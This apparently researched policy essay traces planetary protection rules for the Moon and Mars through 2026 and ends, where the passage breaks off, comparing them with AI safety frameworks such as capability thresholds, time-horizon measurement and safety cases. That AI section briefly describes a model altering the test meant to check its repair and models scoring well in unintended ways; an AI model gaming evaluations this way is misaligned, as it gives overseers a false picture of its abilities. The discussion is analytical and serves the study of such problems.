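The critics' best argument is that strict rules for robots are of little use unless somebody looks for life on Mars before people arrive. A robot carries only the microbes it had at launch, and they gradually die. A crew keeps its microbes alive and produces more, and Conley and Rummel had themselves called some contamination by astronauts "inevitable". Rummel and Conley still asked why robots should be allowed to contaminate Mars first, and insisted that there was time to explore it properly. The critics' argument is a good reason to fly a clean life-detection mission soon, but a much weaker reason to fly a dirty one, since a false detection could use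 up the time left before people arrive.

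## Looser rules for the Moon and the gap for private missions, 2016 to 2026

While scientists argued about Mars, NASA and COSPAR loosened the rules for the Moon. Over the same years, companies and private groups began planning missions beyond Earth orbit, and American officials found that no agency clearly had the power to supervise them there.

### Moon Express and the Tesla

In 2016 Moon Express, a Florida company that wanted to put a small lander on the Moon, became the first private company to win US approval for a mission beyond Earth orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, gave the approval. Before granting a licence, the FAA consults other agencies in a payload review to determine whether launching the payload would endanger public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, or conflict with US international obligations. The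 Outer Space Treaty is one of those obligations, so the FAA can consider contamination.

Moon Express volunteered extra information to show that its plans complied with the treaty. The FAA approved that one mission without promising to treat later ones the same way, but the company never launched the lander. After reviewing private plans for the Moon, the FAA concluded that it might need more authority to evaluate future missions.

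On 6 February 2018 SpaceX launched Elon Musk's Tesla car as the test payload on its first Falcon Heavy rocket. The car went into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars, and nobody had sterilized it. Simulations suggest that over the next million years it is more likely to hit Earth than any other planet. COSPAR's current policy applies its limits on accidental impact to any mission that might drop hardware on Mars, even if Mars is not the target. The operators of a similar flight would therefore have to calculate the risk of hitting Mars if they wanted to follow the policy.

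In both cases, the government's main chance to object came before launch. That limit mattered little for the car, because nobody could steer it after the rocket released it. But a lander's operators keep making decisions after launch, including some that affect contamination.

### The 2019 review

In December 2018 the NASA Advisory Council made a recommendation about COSPAR's policy, based on work by its regulatory and policy committee. NASA responded by setting up an independent review board under the planetary scientist Alan Stern. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*, four of the board's 11 members came from industry: Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group. The board worked from July to September 2019, and its charter called for a "non-consensus" report.

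The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) reprints the board's 34 findings and 43 recommendations. The board thought contamination should be a concern for both private and government missions to places that might support life. But it found that unclear requirements for missions outside NASA were holding back private exploration. It also complained that NASA had added requirements late in some projects, when they were expensive to meet.

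The board asked NASA to study how much of the Moon's surface could move from Category II to Category I, which has no contamination requirements. It argued that scientists could learn nothing about the origin of life from most of the Moon, except from areas near the poles where ice exists.

The board noted that NASA is not a regulator but can influence private missions by making compliance a condition of NASA business or support. It warned that pushing this too far might discourage companies from working with NASA. For missions with little NASA involvement, the board wanted the government to choose an agency to run a regulatory framework, but it did not say which one.

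The National Academies committee that assessed the review agreed with most of it but objected to how it handled the law. The review board had reported a "lack of consensus" about when the Outer Space Treaty matters to private organizations. The committee thought that Article VI clearly required governments to authorize and supervise these organizations, and that the uncertainty was about how American law carried out that duty.

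### NASA's lunar directive of 2020

Scientists had put the Moon in Category I after studying Apollo's dry, lifeless samples. COSPAR moved it to Category II in 2008 because of evidence of ice in permanently shadowed regions, crater floors near the poles that sunlight never reaches. These regions are cold enough to trap water, carbon dioxide and other substances that evaporate easily. The ice may preserve a long record of the chemistry that preceded life. Category II required mission teams to list the organic materials their spacecraft carried, but it did not restrict landings.

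In July 2020 NASA created two lunar categories of its own. The first, I-L, covered most of the Moon and had no requirements. The second, II-L, covered latitudes south of 79°S and north of 86°N, the Apollo landing sites, and other historic places. Missions there had to list biological material, living or dead, and crews had to report the waste they left behind.

NASA loosened its rules for the Moon before completing the study that Stern's board had recommended and the Academies had supported. The directive acknowledged that knowledge of how material moves across the lunar surface was incomplete and that the categories might change.

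Later that year, *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020), by a new National Academies committee, reached conclusions that fit neither of NASA's categories. It called lists of biological material "unimportant" because Earth organisms cannot multiply on the Moon, natural processes will not carry them below the surface, and scientists could identify any they found in a sample. This made the main requirement of II-L, to provide such lists, almost useless for planetary protection.

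The committee was more concerned about rocket exhaust. Recent studies had found that gases from a landing could spread around the Moon within hours, and that some would freeze in the shadowed craters. A lander near the equator could therefore contaminate polar ice, yet NASA's I-L category required no report from it. The damage was likely to be small, because the committee's models suggested very low concentrations and most of the contamination would stay in the top few centimetres, so deeper ice should remain clean.

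Nobody had yet analysed that ice in place, and the committee said it could not determine which areas deserved protection. It thought the conservative course was to keep COSPAR's existing guidance until landers had taken some measurements.

### COSPAR's split of 2021

COSPAR's Panel consulted about 130 lunar specialists in spring 2020, around 40 of them from the United States. Most supported some combination of reporting propellant gases, listing organic materials and setting aside protected areas. In May 2021 the Panel kept the whole Moon in Category II but divided landings into two classes.

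| Rule | Missions covered | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| COSPAR Category II, 2008 to 2021 | All lunar missions | Short mission documents and a list of organic materials |
| NASA I-L, 2020 to 2021 | Most of the Moon | Nothing |
| NASA II-L, 2020 to 2021 | Poles, shadowed regions within those latitudes, historic sites | Biological materials; for crews, also biological waste |
| COSPAR Category II, current | Orbiters and flybys | Short mission documents only |
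| COSPAR Category IIa, current | Landings away from the poles and shadowed regions | Mission documents, plus volatile organics, leftover propellant and exhaust products |
| COSPAR Category IIb, current | Landings at the poles or in any shadowed region | Mission documents, plus a full inventory of organic materials above 1 kg |

COSPAR's approach matched the science better than NASA's. COSPAR asks every landing mission to report what it releases, wherever it lands, and its rules cover shadowed regions outside the polar latitudes, some of which fell outside NASA's boundaries. COSPAR called the result a "net relaxation" for almost all of the Moon, in a statement reprinted in Space Daily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021). COSPAR put the protected regions at less than 1% of the surface, although the two polar caps alone cover slightly more than 1%.

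NASA's separate system lasted little more than a year. In September 2021 the agency cancelled the lunar directive by issuing new requirements, *NPR 8715.24*, and it now uses COSPAR's classes.

Many proposed missions would go to the small protected area. In March 2026 NASA announced plans for a base near the south pole, with up to 30 robotic landings starting in 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *Ignition* (2026). Landings within the polar zone would fall under Category IIb, which requires the fullest reporting, but no rule limits the type or quantity of organic material they may leave.

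The same month, Benardini and colleagues told a National Academies committee that the pace and complexity of lunar missions were starting to raise doubts about the value of reporting. They suggested that a programme might report its first mission in full and then only what changed on later ones. They also noted that mission teams already keep most of the data. The reports could help a scientist who finds an unexpected molecule in polar ice, or a company that finds impurities in water it has extracted. But in 2020 NASA's planetary protection officer admitted that the agency didn't organize its inventories for easy use in planning missions.

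### Science, Artemis or business?

Science justified relaxing some of the rules, since organisms from Earth did not threaten lunar research. But no one had taken new measurements from the surface of the polar ice since COSPAR tightened the rules in 2008. The science supported treating the poles differently from the rest of the Moon, but not NASA's decision to stop collecting organic inventories from landers altogether.

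The timing had more to do with Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. The White House wanted a landing by 2024, and the National Academies listed that goal among the reasons scientists, exploration planners and companies felt the matter was urgent. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, defended the directive's polar exception by saying NASA needed to protect "very important scientific sites", as Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) reported.

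Direct evidence also points to commercial influence. Stern's board argued that different categories for different parts of the Moon would simplify exploration for both private and government missions. It also reminded NASA that encouraging commercial space activity was national policy. When NASA released the directives, it listed commercial activity among the things its planetary protection office was meant to enable, according to SpaceNews.

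The evidence that the old rules burdened companies is much weaker. Category II required only documents, and NASA had routinely prepared such inventories. The Academies heard conflicting claims about whether the paperwork cost too much for small private missions and could not verify them. Artemis and commercial interests probably explain why NASA acted in 2020 without waiting for the study. By 2021 COSPAR had the committee's report and its own survey results, and it kept the part of the rule that scientists had given good reasons for.

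### The tardigrades on Beresheet

In February 2019 a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida carrying Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. The lander crashed on the Moon on 11 April. That August the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that had put a miniature library on board, disclosed that the library contained thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water.

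The FAA had licensed the launch without knowing about the tardigrades. The foundation had allegedly not told the launch provider that its payload contained biological material, although NASA's guidance called for disclosure to the FAA during licensing. Stern's board thought the FAA would probably have approved the tardigrades readily if someone had declared them, because the Moon was in Category II. They could not have spread there anyway, so the main problem was that one payload owner had bypassed the review by keeping quiet.

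An inspection might not have caught the animals. The board said it was impractical for launch companies to determine what biological material every payload contained, especially if a customer falsified the documents. NASA had some influence over SpaceIL because it had supplied a laser reflector and help with communications, but that influence was little use if SpaceIL did not know what was in the library either.

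The board recommended punishing whoever broke the reporting rules instead of inspecting everyone more heavily. This seems fair to honest companies, but the National Academies committee asked which legal requirement the payload's owner had broken and what penalty the government could impose, and the board had not answered either question. NASA's guidance was a weak basis for finding a violation or imposing a penalty. The agency's current requirements state that they do "not bind the public" except where a law or contract makes them binding.

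A law requiring owners to sign a declaration of their payloads' biological contents would fill part of this gap at little cost. An owner determined to lie still could, but the government could then hold that owner responsible. Such a law would also have protected SpaceIL and the launch company from blame for material they had not been told about.

### Who supervises a mission after launch

American law divides commercial space activity among three agencies. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth. In 2018 the National Academies found that no federal agency had jurisdiction to authorize and continually supervise what companies do in space between launch and re-entry.

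An FAA representative told the Academies in November 2019 that the agency's existing powers were enough to evaluate contamination when it licensed launches and re-entries. This answers part of the criticism, because the FAA can refuse a launch if the plan is unacceptable. However, the FAA can apparently reject NASA's advice, so a company cannot be sure which contamination standard it will have to meet. Approving a plan before launch is also different from supervising the mission afterward. NASA could bar its own Curiosity rover from Special Regions, but no agency has clear authority to do the same to a private rover already on Mars.

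Congress and successive administrations have tried to settle this since 2015. That year's commercial launch act required the Obama administration to produce a plan, and it chose the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill giving it the job almost passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a proposal just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and both stalled, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

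In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an authorization process for "novel" space activities, a term the order does not define. Mondaq's *The US Office Of Space Commerce Seeks Industry Feedback* reported that officials told companies that December they were considering lunar operations and the use of space resources, among other activities.

Commerce published its proposal in March 2026. A company would submit one application for a Space Commerce Certification, and Commerce would coordinate the review by other agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the process had a "presumption of approval". Commerce opened a pilot on 20 August and invited companies to apply by 5 October. It expected to consult agencies including NASA and the State Department, so the review could cover contamination. But the pilot is voluntary, its certificates have no direct legal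 effect, and companies still need their usual licences (Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026)).

Lawyers have questioned whether Commerce can create the system without the public rulemaking that federal law normally requires. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) points out that Commerce tells companies they may use existing licensing processes instead, but also claims that its proposal covers activities those processes don't address. In *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, Swope (2026) warned that the certification might increase uncertainty for companies. For contamination, the larger problem is that a voluntary certificate doesn't restrain an operator that never applies or that changes its plans after launch.

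The FAA's latest proposals don't solve this either. In November 2026 it proposed changing its rules on aborting rocket flights and on re-entry risks, with a broader licensing overhaul due in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

A national law can cover the whole mission, as Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 does. It requires British companies to have a licence for activities in outer space, including those after launch. As a condition of the licence, the government can require them to prevent contamination of outer space and let officials inspect their equipment. The act sets no spore limits, so officials would still have to choose a standard such as COSPAR's.

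The European Commission's proposed EU Space Act, published in June 2025, concentrates on collisions and debris, cybersecurity, and the environmental footprint of space activities. The Commission wanted the rules to apply from 2030. The Act would leave responsibility for contamination by European companies mainly with national governments.

### A private Starship on Mars

SpaceX designed its Starship rocket to carry people and cargo to Mars. Musk had hoped to send the first ones there without crews in late 2026, but in February he said the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon. He expected SpaceX to begin work on a Martian city in about five to seven years.

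A US presidential memorandum on space transportation in August 2026 directed NASA to promote private robotic access to the Martian surface and to study commercial ways of sending people there, according to La Unión Digital's *Por órdenes de Trump, la NASA deberá explorar un plan comercial*. NASA would therefore encourage private landings while also serving as the government's main adviser on whether they were clean enough.

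Suppose SpaceX paid for an uncrewed landing itself and used no NASA equipment or services.

| Organization | Its role | Could it stop the mission over contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Licenses the launch and reviews the payload | Yes before launch, by its own account of its powers |
| FCC | Licenses radio frequencies | Contamination is not part of its job |
| Department of Commerce | Offers a voluntary certificate | No |
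| NASA | Advises the FAA if asked | No |
| COSPAR | Publishes guidelines and advises on request | No |

Starship's size would make the FAA's decision difficult. A plain cylinder of roughly its dimensions, 9 metres wide and 50 metres tall, has about 1,400 square metres of outer wall. To meet COSPAR's limit of 300,000 surface spores for a Mars lander, that wall could carry an average of only about 210 spores per square metre, even if every other surface were sterile. The cargo hold and engine bay would probably bring the total area above 1,500 square metres, beyond which NASA considers its present requirements insufficient. COSPAR also recommends assembling Mars landers in cleanrooms, but SpaceX builds Starships in large factory halls.

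COSPAR's standard is voluntary, so the FAA could accept a different one. Both organizations that might advise the FAA were reconsidering their own standards. The directive that Cowing posted in September 2026 mentioned possible consequences for commercial and private missions and called for recommendations by December.

Timing would also limit the FAA's control. A Starship bound for Mars would need to refuel in Earth orbit before leaving, so SpaceX could still change the landing site weeks after takeoff. If it chose a site that might be wet, no American agency would have clear authority to order SpaceX to land elsewhere. The FAA could threaten to withhold future licences, which would matter a great deal to SpaceX because it launches so often. Other governments could request consultations but could not block the landing.

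If SpaceX used NASA's tracking stations or carried a NASA instrument, NASA could impose its contamination rules by contract. Bringing a Starship back to Earth would also require an FAA re-entry licence. The FAA said in 2019 that this licence lets it consider contamination, but in 2018 the Academies had found that neither Congress nor the White House had explicitly said whether the licence covers plans for containing Martian material.

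## Human missions to Mars and the return to probability limits, 2002 to 2026

NASA and SpaceX both want to send people to Mars, but COSPAR's spore limits for Mars landers would not work for a crewed mission. The limits depend on engineers being able to count a spacecraft's spores before launch and on that number not rising afterwards. Nobody can sterilize astronauts, and their microbes keep multiplying throughout the mission. NASA's *Architecture-Driven Planetary Protection Considerations* (2025), a white paper on the agency's Moon and Mars plans, describes people on the surface as a "continuous contamination source", however clean their hardware is.

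Much of this contamination would escape through ordinary equipment. Today's space suits hold higher pressure inside than outside, and their designers accept small leaks at the joints and seals. On Mars, those leaks would carry human microbes onto the ground. Habitats, airlocks and crewed rovers would also leak or vent air. Filters could reduce the leaks and microbial monitoring could track them, but neither would stop them completely. Apollo crews left their waste on the Moon, where microbes were unlikely to survive, but a Mars crew might have to seal, destroy or bring home its waste.

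The return trip could bring Martian contamination to Earth. NASA has considered moving the crew and sealed samples from the dusty vehicle that leaves Mars into a separate, "Mars-free" ship for the journey home. The astronauts would still have been exposed, so the agency also says it may need quarantine facilities.

### The same goals, without a number

NASA and the European Space Agency began studying planetary protection for crewed missions in 2001, and COSPAR based its principles for such missions on that work (Spry, Race and colleagues, 2024, *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars*). COSPAR insists that the goals should not be relaxed for people, but it accepts that the detailed guidelines may differ and that a crew cannot do everything inside closed systems. It therefore expects some contamination, but it has never said how much is acceptable.

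Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) presented COSPAR's Panel with *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, which traces how the general duty to avoid harmful contamination becomes instructions for engineers. For a robotic lander, the duty leads to a limit of 500,000 spores, and then to instructions such as baking a rover's wiring at 150°C for 25 hours. For a crewed mission, they could fill in only the general duty. They put a question mark beside the acceptable probability of contamination and "TBD" (to be determined) at every later step.

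NASA had tried to fill the gap in 2020 with an interim directive on human missions to Mars. In it, NASA told staff to develop ways to monitor microbes around a crew and technologies to limit leaks, and to learn how the Martian environment moves and kills released organisms. NASA had cancelled the directive by January 2026, according to another set of slides by Benardini and colleagues. NASA's detailed procedural requirements, NPR 8715.24, covered only robotic missions.

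The cancellation may have been administrative. NASA intended to write one set of requirements for both robots and crews, according to *CoPP Meeting December 2025* (2025), a summary by the National Academies committee that advises NASA on planetary protection. But until NASA finishes those requirements, mission designers have no detailed rules for a crew.

### Separating crews from possible life

The committee also planned to study "human exploration zones", which another National Academies report had raised as a way to keep doing science during human missions. NASA's white paper describes a similar idea, in which astronauts would stay out of regions more likely to hold evidence of life and clean robots would go there instead. Drilling and nuclear power might need separate restrictions, presumably because a borehole or a reactor's heat could bring microbes into contact with water.

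Zoning would allow contamination in some parts of Mars to protect others. CETEX proposed a similar scheme for the Moon in 1958, but Lederberg's group pointed out that impact debris could land anywhere. On Mars the difficulty is wind, which could spread microbes that dust shelters from sunlight. NASA still lists the natural transport of contamination as a knowledge gap. Scientists cannot say how wide a buffer a zone needs until they know how far a living microbe can travel.

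Crews may also want to land near places that biologists want to protect. In March 2026 NASA announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a mission due to launch before the end of 2028. The Planetary Society reports that the mission's helicopters would scout landing sites and search for underground ice. A crew could use the ice for water, but some of it might lie in ground that COSPAR would have to treat as a Special Region.

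Agencies could also keep people away from possible life until the most vulnerable research is finished. *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026) describes an international working group that has been ranking investigations for this purpose. The group is asking which features of Mars are most likely to change once people and their equipment arrive, and what robots could learn beforehand to protect crews and Earth. It can only advise, so its ranking will matter only if agencies pay for the highest-ranked investigations.

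### How the rules began to change

COSPAR was discussing probability again well before Isaacman's directive. COSPAR (2025) lists probabilistic risk assessment among the subjects of its London meeting in April 2024. The Panel first discussed specific changes to the Mars policy in January 2026, at the meeting where Benardini and his colleagues argued that the existing rules did not work for crews, very large robotic craft or missions that use Martian resources.

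Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, later described the Panel's thinking, none of it yet agreed, to the National Academies. They said a probability limit would leave room for "creative solutions to accommodate crewed missions". They also asked whether the 50-year period of biological exploration needed revising, and mentioned possibly removing the special category for missions that look for life.

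At the end of August, NASA invited outside experts to join M-FORCE, a temporary team that would reassess the chances that microbes would be released, survive and grow on Mars (call reproduced in Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). Applications for the three-month project closed on 11 September. NASA limited the work to orbiters and ordinary landers, two categories designed for robots, so the team's results would apply to crews only indirectly.

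On 29 September Cowing posted Isaacman's directive. Isaacman ordered NASA to return immediately to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission as a baseline, and told the planetary protection officer to recommend a modernized framework by December. The team that was supposed to update the calculations had not yet reported.

COSPAR's Panel endorsed its own proposal the same day, after what it called a year-long consultation. Under the proposal, a Mars mission could either follow the existing prescriptive rules, such as spore limits, or model its contamination risks to show that it met a probability limit. The announcement, which Cowing reposted, only outlines the new text.

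### Where the two texts differ

| Question | Isaacman's directive | COSPAR Panel's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 per mission, as a baseline | 1 in 10,000 per mission |
| Period covered | None stated | 50 years |
| Destinations | All bodies NASA explores | Mars |
| Existing spore limits | To give way to modelling, except for life-seeking missions | Remain available as an alternative |
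| Who sets the inputs | NASA's planetary protection officer leads the assessment, consulting its science directorate | Missions do their own modelling; the announcement does not say who approves the values |
| Life-detection missions | Keep existing requirements | No separate rule announced |
| International alignment | Engage COSPAR "as appropriate" while preserving NASA's aims | Offered as a common standard to all spacefaring nations |

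The directive does not specify a time period, which matters because a microbe sealed inside a dead lander may escape decades after the mission ends. Isaacman wrote that the original 50-year period was coming to a close. Doran and Olson-Francis gave a reason to doubt that the exploration it was meant to protect is nearly finished. They said that planners in the early 1960s expected about 100 missions during the period of exploration. More than 60 missions have tried to reach Mars since then, but only about 24 succeeded and 10 made soft landings.

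Neither text, as published, sets a cap on the combined risk from all missions like the one COSPAR set in the 1960s. Ten missions that each just met the limit would together reach that old ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

The directive's exception for missions that search for life keeps a spacecraft's own microbes from contaminating its instruments, but it doesn't stop other missions from contaminating the ground that spacecraft will study. A cargo lander that met only the probability limit could contaminate a promising site years before a clean rover reached it. COSPAR's proposal could allow the same thing, depending on the definition of "contamination event", which is not in the announcement. If the term means that a living microbe reaches the surface, no crewed mission could comply. If it means that microbes grow there, compliance would depend mainly on the probability of growth, which is the hardest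 part for scientists to estimate.

The two texts are closer on international alignment than their tone suggests. If COSPAR adopts the proposal, a NASA mission to Mars could use a probability limit and still follow the international policy, as long as the limit covered the full 50 years. Other agencies could keep counting spores. But Isaacman did not make NASA's change conditional on COSPAR's approval.

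### A lower threshold or a lighter burden?

Isaacman wrote that NASA's objective was to "further reduce this threshold", based on what science, reliability data and NASA's goals support. Literally, this means a stricter limit, since 1 in 100,000 is lower than 1 in 10,000. But he may have meant a looser one, because he also wanted to replace "procedure-heavy" rules so that NASA could explore faster, and people often talk about reducing a threshold when they mean making it easier to pass.

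The literal reading fits the words better, but the lighter one fits much of the rest of the directive. Both could be true if NASA expects new data to lower the calculated risk enough for missions to meet a stricter limit with less cleaning. NASA would need to publish a number to settle the question.

Even the present limit of 1 in 10,000 could be hard for a crewed mission to meet. If a base leaked 2 million living microbes a day for 500 days, it would release a billion. To stay within the limit, each microbe's chance of surviving and multiplying would have to be less than 1 in 10 trillion. That is a thousand times lower than the ceiling that the Space Science Board's committee gave in 1978 for surface soil away from the poles. The leak rate is invented, and sunlight would kill many of the microbes, but the example shows that a probability limit is not automatically lenient.

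With so many microbes, the risk depends mainly on whether they could grow anywhere within reach. If scientists put the chance that such a place exists at 1 in 1,000, and enough microbes escaped to reach it, the risk of contamination would be ten times the limit. Choosing a different landing site might then reduce the risk more than fitting better filters.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December, COSPAR had not announced that its Bureau had approved the Mars proposal, so this decision was taking longer than the one on icy worlds had. The January 2026 policy, with its spore limits, remained the international standard.

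NASA had not published M-FORCE's report or the recommendations due that month. The team had met in Cleveland by late October. NASA said the findings would go to Isaacman "in the coming weeks" and promised to release them to other scientists "once approved" (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*).

It was also unclear whether NPR 8715.24 was still in force. NASA's January slides gave its expiry date as 24 September 2026, five days before Isaacman's directive appeared, and there was no public sign of an extension or replacement. His order that life-seeking missions keep their "existing requirements" makes sense only if those requirements still apply. NASA's technical standard and its broader safety policy are separate documents, so the expiry alone would not have removed every rule.

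There was little published reaction. The Israeli science journalist Avi Blizovsky, in the Hebrew article *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (2026), wrote that modelling could match precautions more closely to each mission, but that a model's value depends on its assumptions and on how people test it.

### Better data or a convenient model

The case for change is strongest for crewed missions, because limiting spores before launch does not control what people release afterwards. A probability model can include leaks, wind, sunlight and the distance to a possible Special Region. Designers also get credit for precautions that a spore count leaves out, such as a better airlock. Scientists know far more about Martian weather and soil than they did in 1978, when only two landers had tested the ground.

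However, more data has not settled how likely microbes are to grow on Mars. Doran and Olson-Francis described a 2026 experiment in which DNA built up in simulated Martian soil at a water activity of 0.34, well below COSPAR's limit of 0.5. Microbes may have been multiplying, though DNA alone does not prove it. The researchers also noted that Mars today never has enough water and enough warmth at the same time. If other laboratories confirm growth in such dry conditions, COSPAR may have to widen its definition of a Special Region.

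NASA also chose the probability limit before it had the risk model. In January, Benardini and his colleagues still listed the atmospheric, geological, biological and hardware models as future work. In June, a National Academies meeting was due to propose research that might be needed before building a risk model for growth on Mars, according to Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* (2026). Isaacman ordered the return to a probability limit less than four months later.

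A flexible model makes it easier for a project to choose assumptions that let it launch on time. If all of a lander's microbes reached the soil alive, the limit would allow about 100 of them under the growth estimate NASA used for Viking, and about a million under the 1978 estimate for surface soil. Changing that one estimate could allow a project that was far over the limit to pass. Uncertainty about the estimate helped lead COSPAR away from such calculations in 1984.

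NASA chose M-FORCE's eight outside members through an open call, and they include Parag Vaishampayan, who helped identify a new bacterium in spacecraft cleanrooms. But NASA will also approve the release of the group's findings, which it says should help keep its framework "aligned with the agency's ambitions for accelerated exploration". Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for the full calculations, although there is no evidence that anyone has adjusted M-FORCE's numbers to suit a mission.

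NASA already has a partial safeguard for missions to icy worlds. Project engineers estimate what they control, such as the spacecraft's reliability, path and cleanliness at launch, while NASA's scientists estimate how microbes would move, survive and grow after arrival. If NASA divided the work the same way for Mars, published the growth estimates and fixed them before a project chose its design, a team running late could not choose a more favourable number to stay on schedule. Review by scientists outside NASA would make the safeguard stronger, because NASA's own scientists work for the agency that sets the launch date.

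## How far planetary protection is a precedent for AI rules written before a catastrophe

While NASA and COSPAR were revising their limits for Mars in 2026, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) developers were also writing rules against disasters that had not happened. They feared that an advanced AI system might help someone kill large numbers of people, or that people might lose control of one. Planetary protection is a natural precedent to consider, but no published work seems to compare COSPAR's rules with rules for AI.

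### Existing comparisons

Writers on AI policy have mostly looked for precedents outside planetary protection. Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) reviews how analogies shape AI policy. According to *AI metaphor studies* (2025), Maas sorted 55 analogies into five categories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists organizations that scholars have used as models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the physics laboratory CERN. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws its lessons from international security agreements.

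Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, offered the Outer Space Treaty as evidence that rival powers can agree on rules for an uncertain technology in a dangerous period, though she did not discuss contamination. She thought the treaty's limited scope was a strength, because the negotiators did not wait until they could predict every problem. She also wrote that they had not expected spaceflight to become so much cheaper, or private groups to afford it. That is a little unfair, since they argued about companies and made governments responsible for them in Article VI. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review essay on her later book, Harding believes the United States now has another chance to lead.

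Writers have come closest to comparing planetary protection with AI when discussing the Apollo quarantine. Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* examines the quarantine as a case of a government acting against a completely hypothetical threat to humanity, but does not apply it to AI. Scoles reports Degroot's view that scientific projects, including AI, tend to play down risks to humanity's survival and concentrate on smaller, likelier problems. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares AI with four earlier cases, none of them from planetary protection, though a reader suggested adding Apollo.

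*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* uses Apollo's engineering reviews as a model, and *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* examines what space rules can learn from regulation on Earth. None of these works appears to compare COSPAR's categories, spore counts and probability limits with the rules for AI, so anyone making that comparison has to work from the rules themselves rather than from an established debate.

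### Mission categories and capability thresholds

COSPAR sorts missions into categories, and some AI developers sort their models by capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity, with stricter safeguards at the Critical level. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that, as a precaution, it was treating the model as High. In September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

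OpenAI's precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex resembles COSPAR's approach to icy worlds, where a mission falls in the strict category unless its team can justify a lighter one. But COSPAR writes categories for many organizations, whereas OpenAI wrote its own thresholds and decides which of its models have crossed them.

The timing also differs. Scientists can categorize a Mars lander by its destination before anyone builds it, but a developer learns what a model can do mainly by training and testing it. By the time the developer knows the right level, the model already exists and staff may be using it.

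AI capabilities also change much faster than knowledge of other planets. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity and its first rated Critical. COSPAR spent about two years on its icy-worlds rules, which was acceptable for missions that take a decade to prepare. An AI rule that took two years to revise could be out of date before it came into effect.

### Spore counts and time horizons

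METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Like a spore count, a time horizon is a measurable proxy for something harder to measure. But it isn't a safety limit, and a model with a long time horizon is not necessarily dangerous.

In June 2026 METR published time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates varied with how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider them robust. If a model has to repair a program and instead alters the test that checks the repair, evaluators could score this as a success or a failure, or leave it out, and each choice could give a different time horizon. Planetary protection has a milder version of this problem, because a spore estimate depends on what share of the spores engineers assume their test recovers.

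Measurement is harder for AI because a model can affect the test, whereas spores do not behave differently when someone counts them. A model trained to get high scores may get them in ways the test's designers did not intend, and the score then no longer shows how well it can do the task.

Both measurements are also least reliable at the extremes, where safety decisions may depend on them. The spore test cannot confirm that a spacecraft carries as few as 30 spores, and METR said in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Where the spore test falls short, COSPAR uses an estimate of how many spores sterilization kills. AI developers have no comparable estimate, because nobody has established how much a given amount of safety training reduces the chance of serious harm.

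### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its 2026 policy, COSPAR says that teams calculating the probability of contamination may consider a "safety case assured approach", but it doesn't prescribe a format. It also recommends a "reasoned argument" for every mission, which is much the same idea.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. This would address the timing problem with capability thresholds, because a developer would have to make its argument before the model existed. But the argument would also be harder to support, because the developer would have to predict what an untrained model will be able to do. Spacecraft engineers, by contrast, can measure how many spores a lander carries and calculate where it will go.

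In 2012, a US committee rejected the method for calculating the risk of contaminating Europa, partly because it multiplied factors that depended on one another. The same mistake could make an argument for an AI system's safety look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If the same trick defeats all of them, they could fail together once in 100. A reviewer should ask for evidence of independence before accepting the one-in-a-million figure.

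A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. NASA's planetary protection officer could keep Perseverance from launching, which gave the project a strong reason to take the officer's objections seriously. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* points out that others besides Apollo's contractors checked the contractors' systems, and that review boards could halt progress. NASA was less strict about the lunar quarantine, where the heads of the laboratory's test areas certified their own readiness.

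### Voluntary commitments

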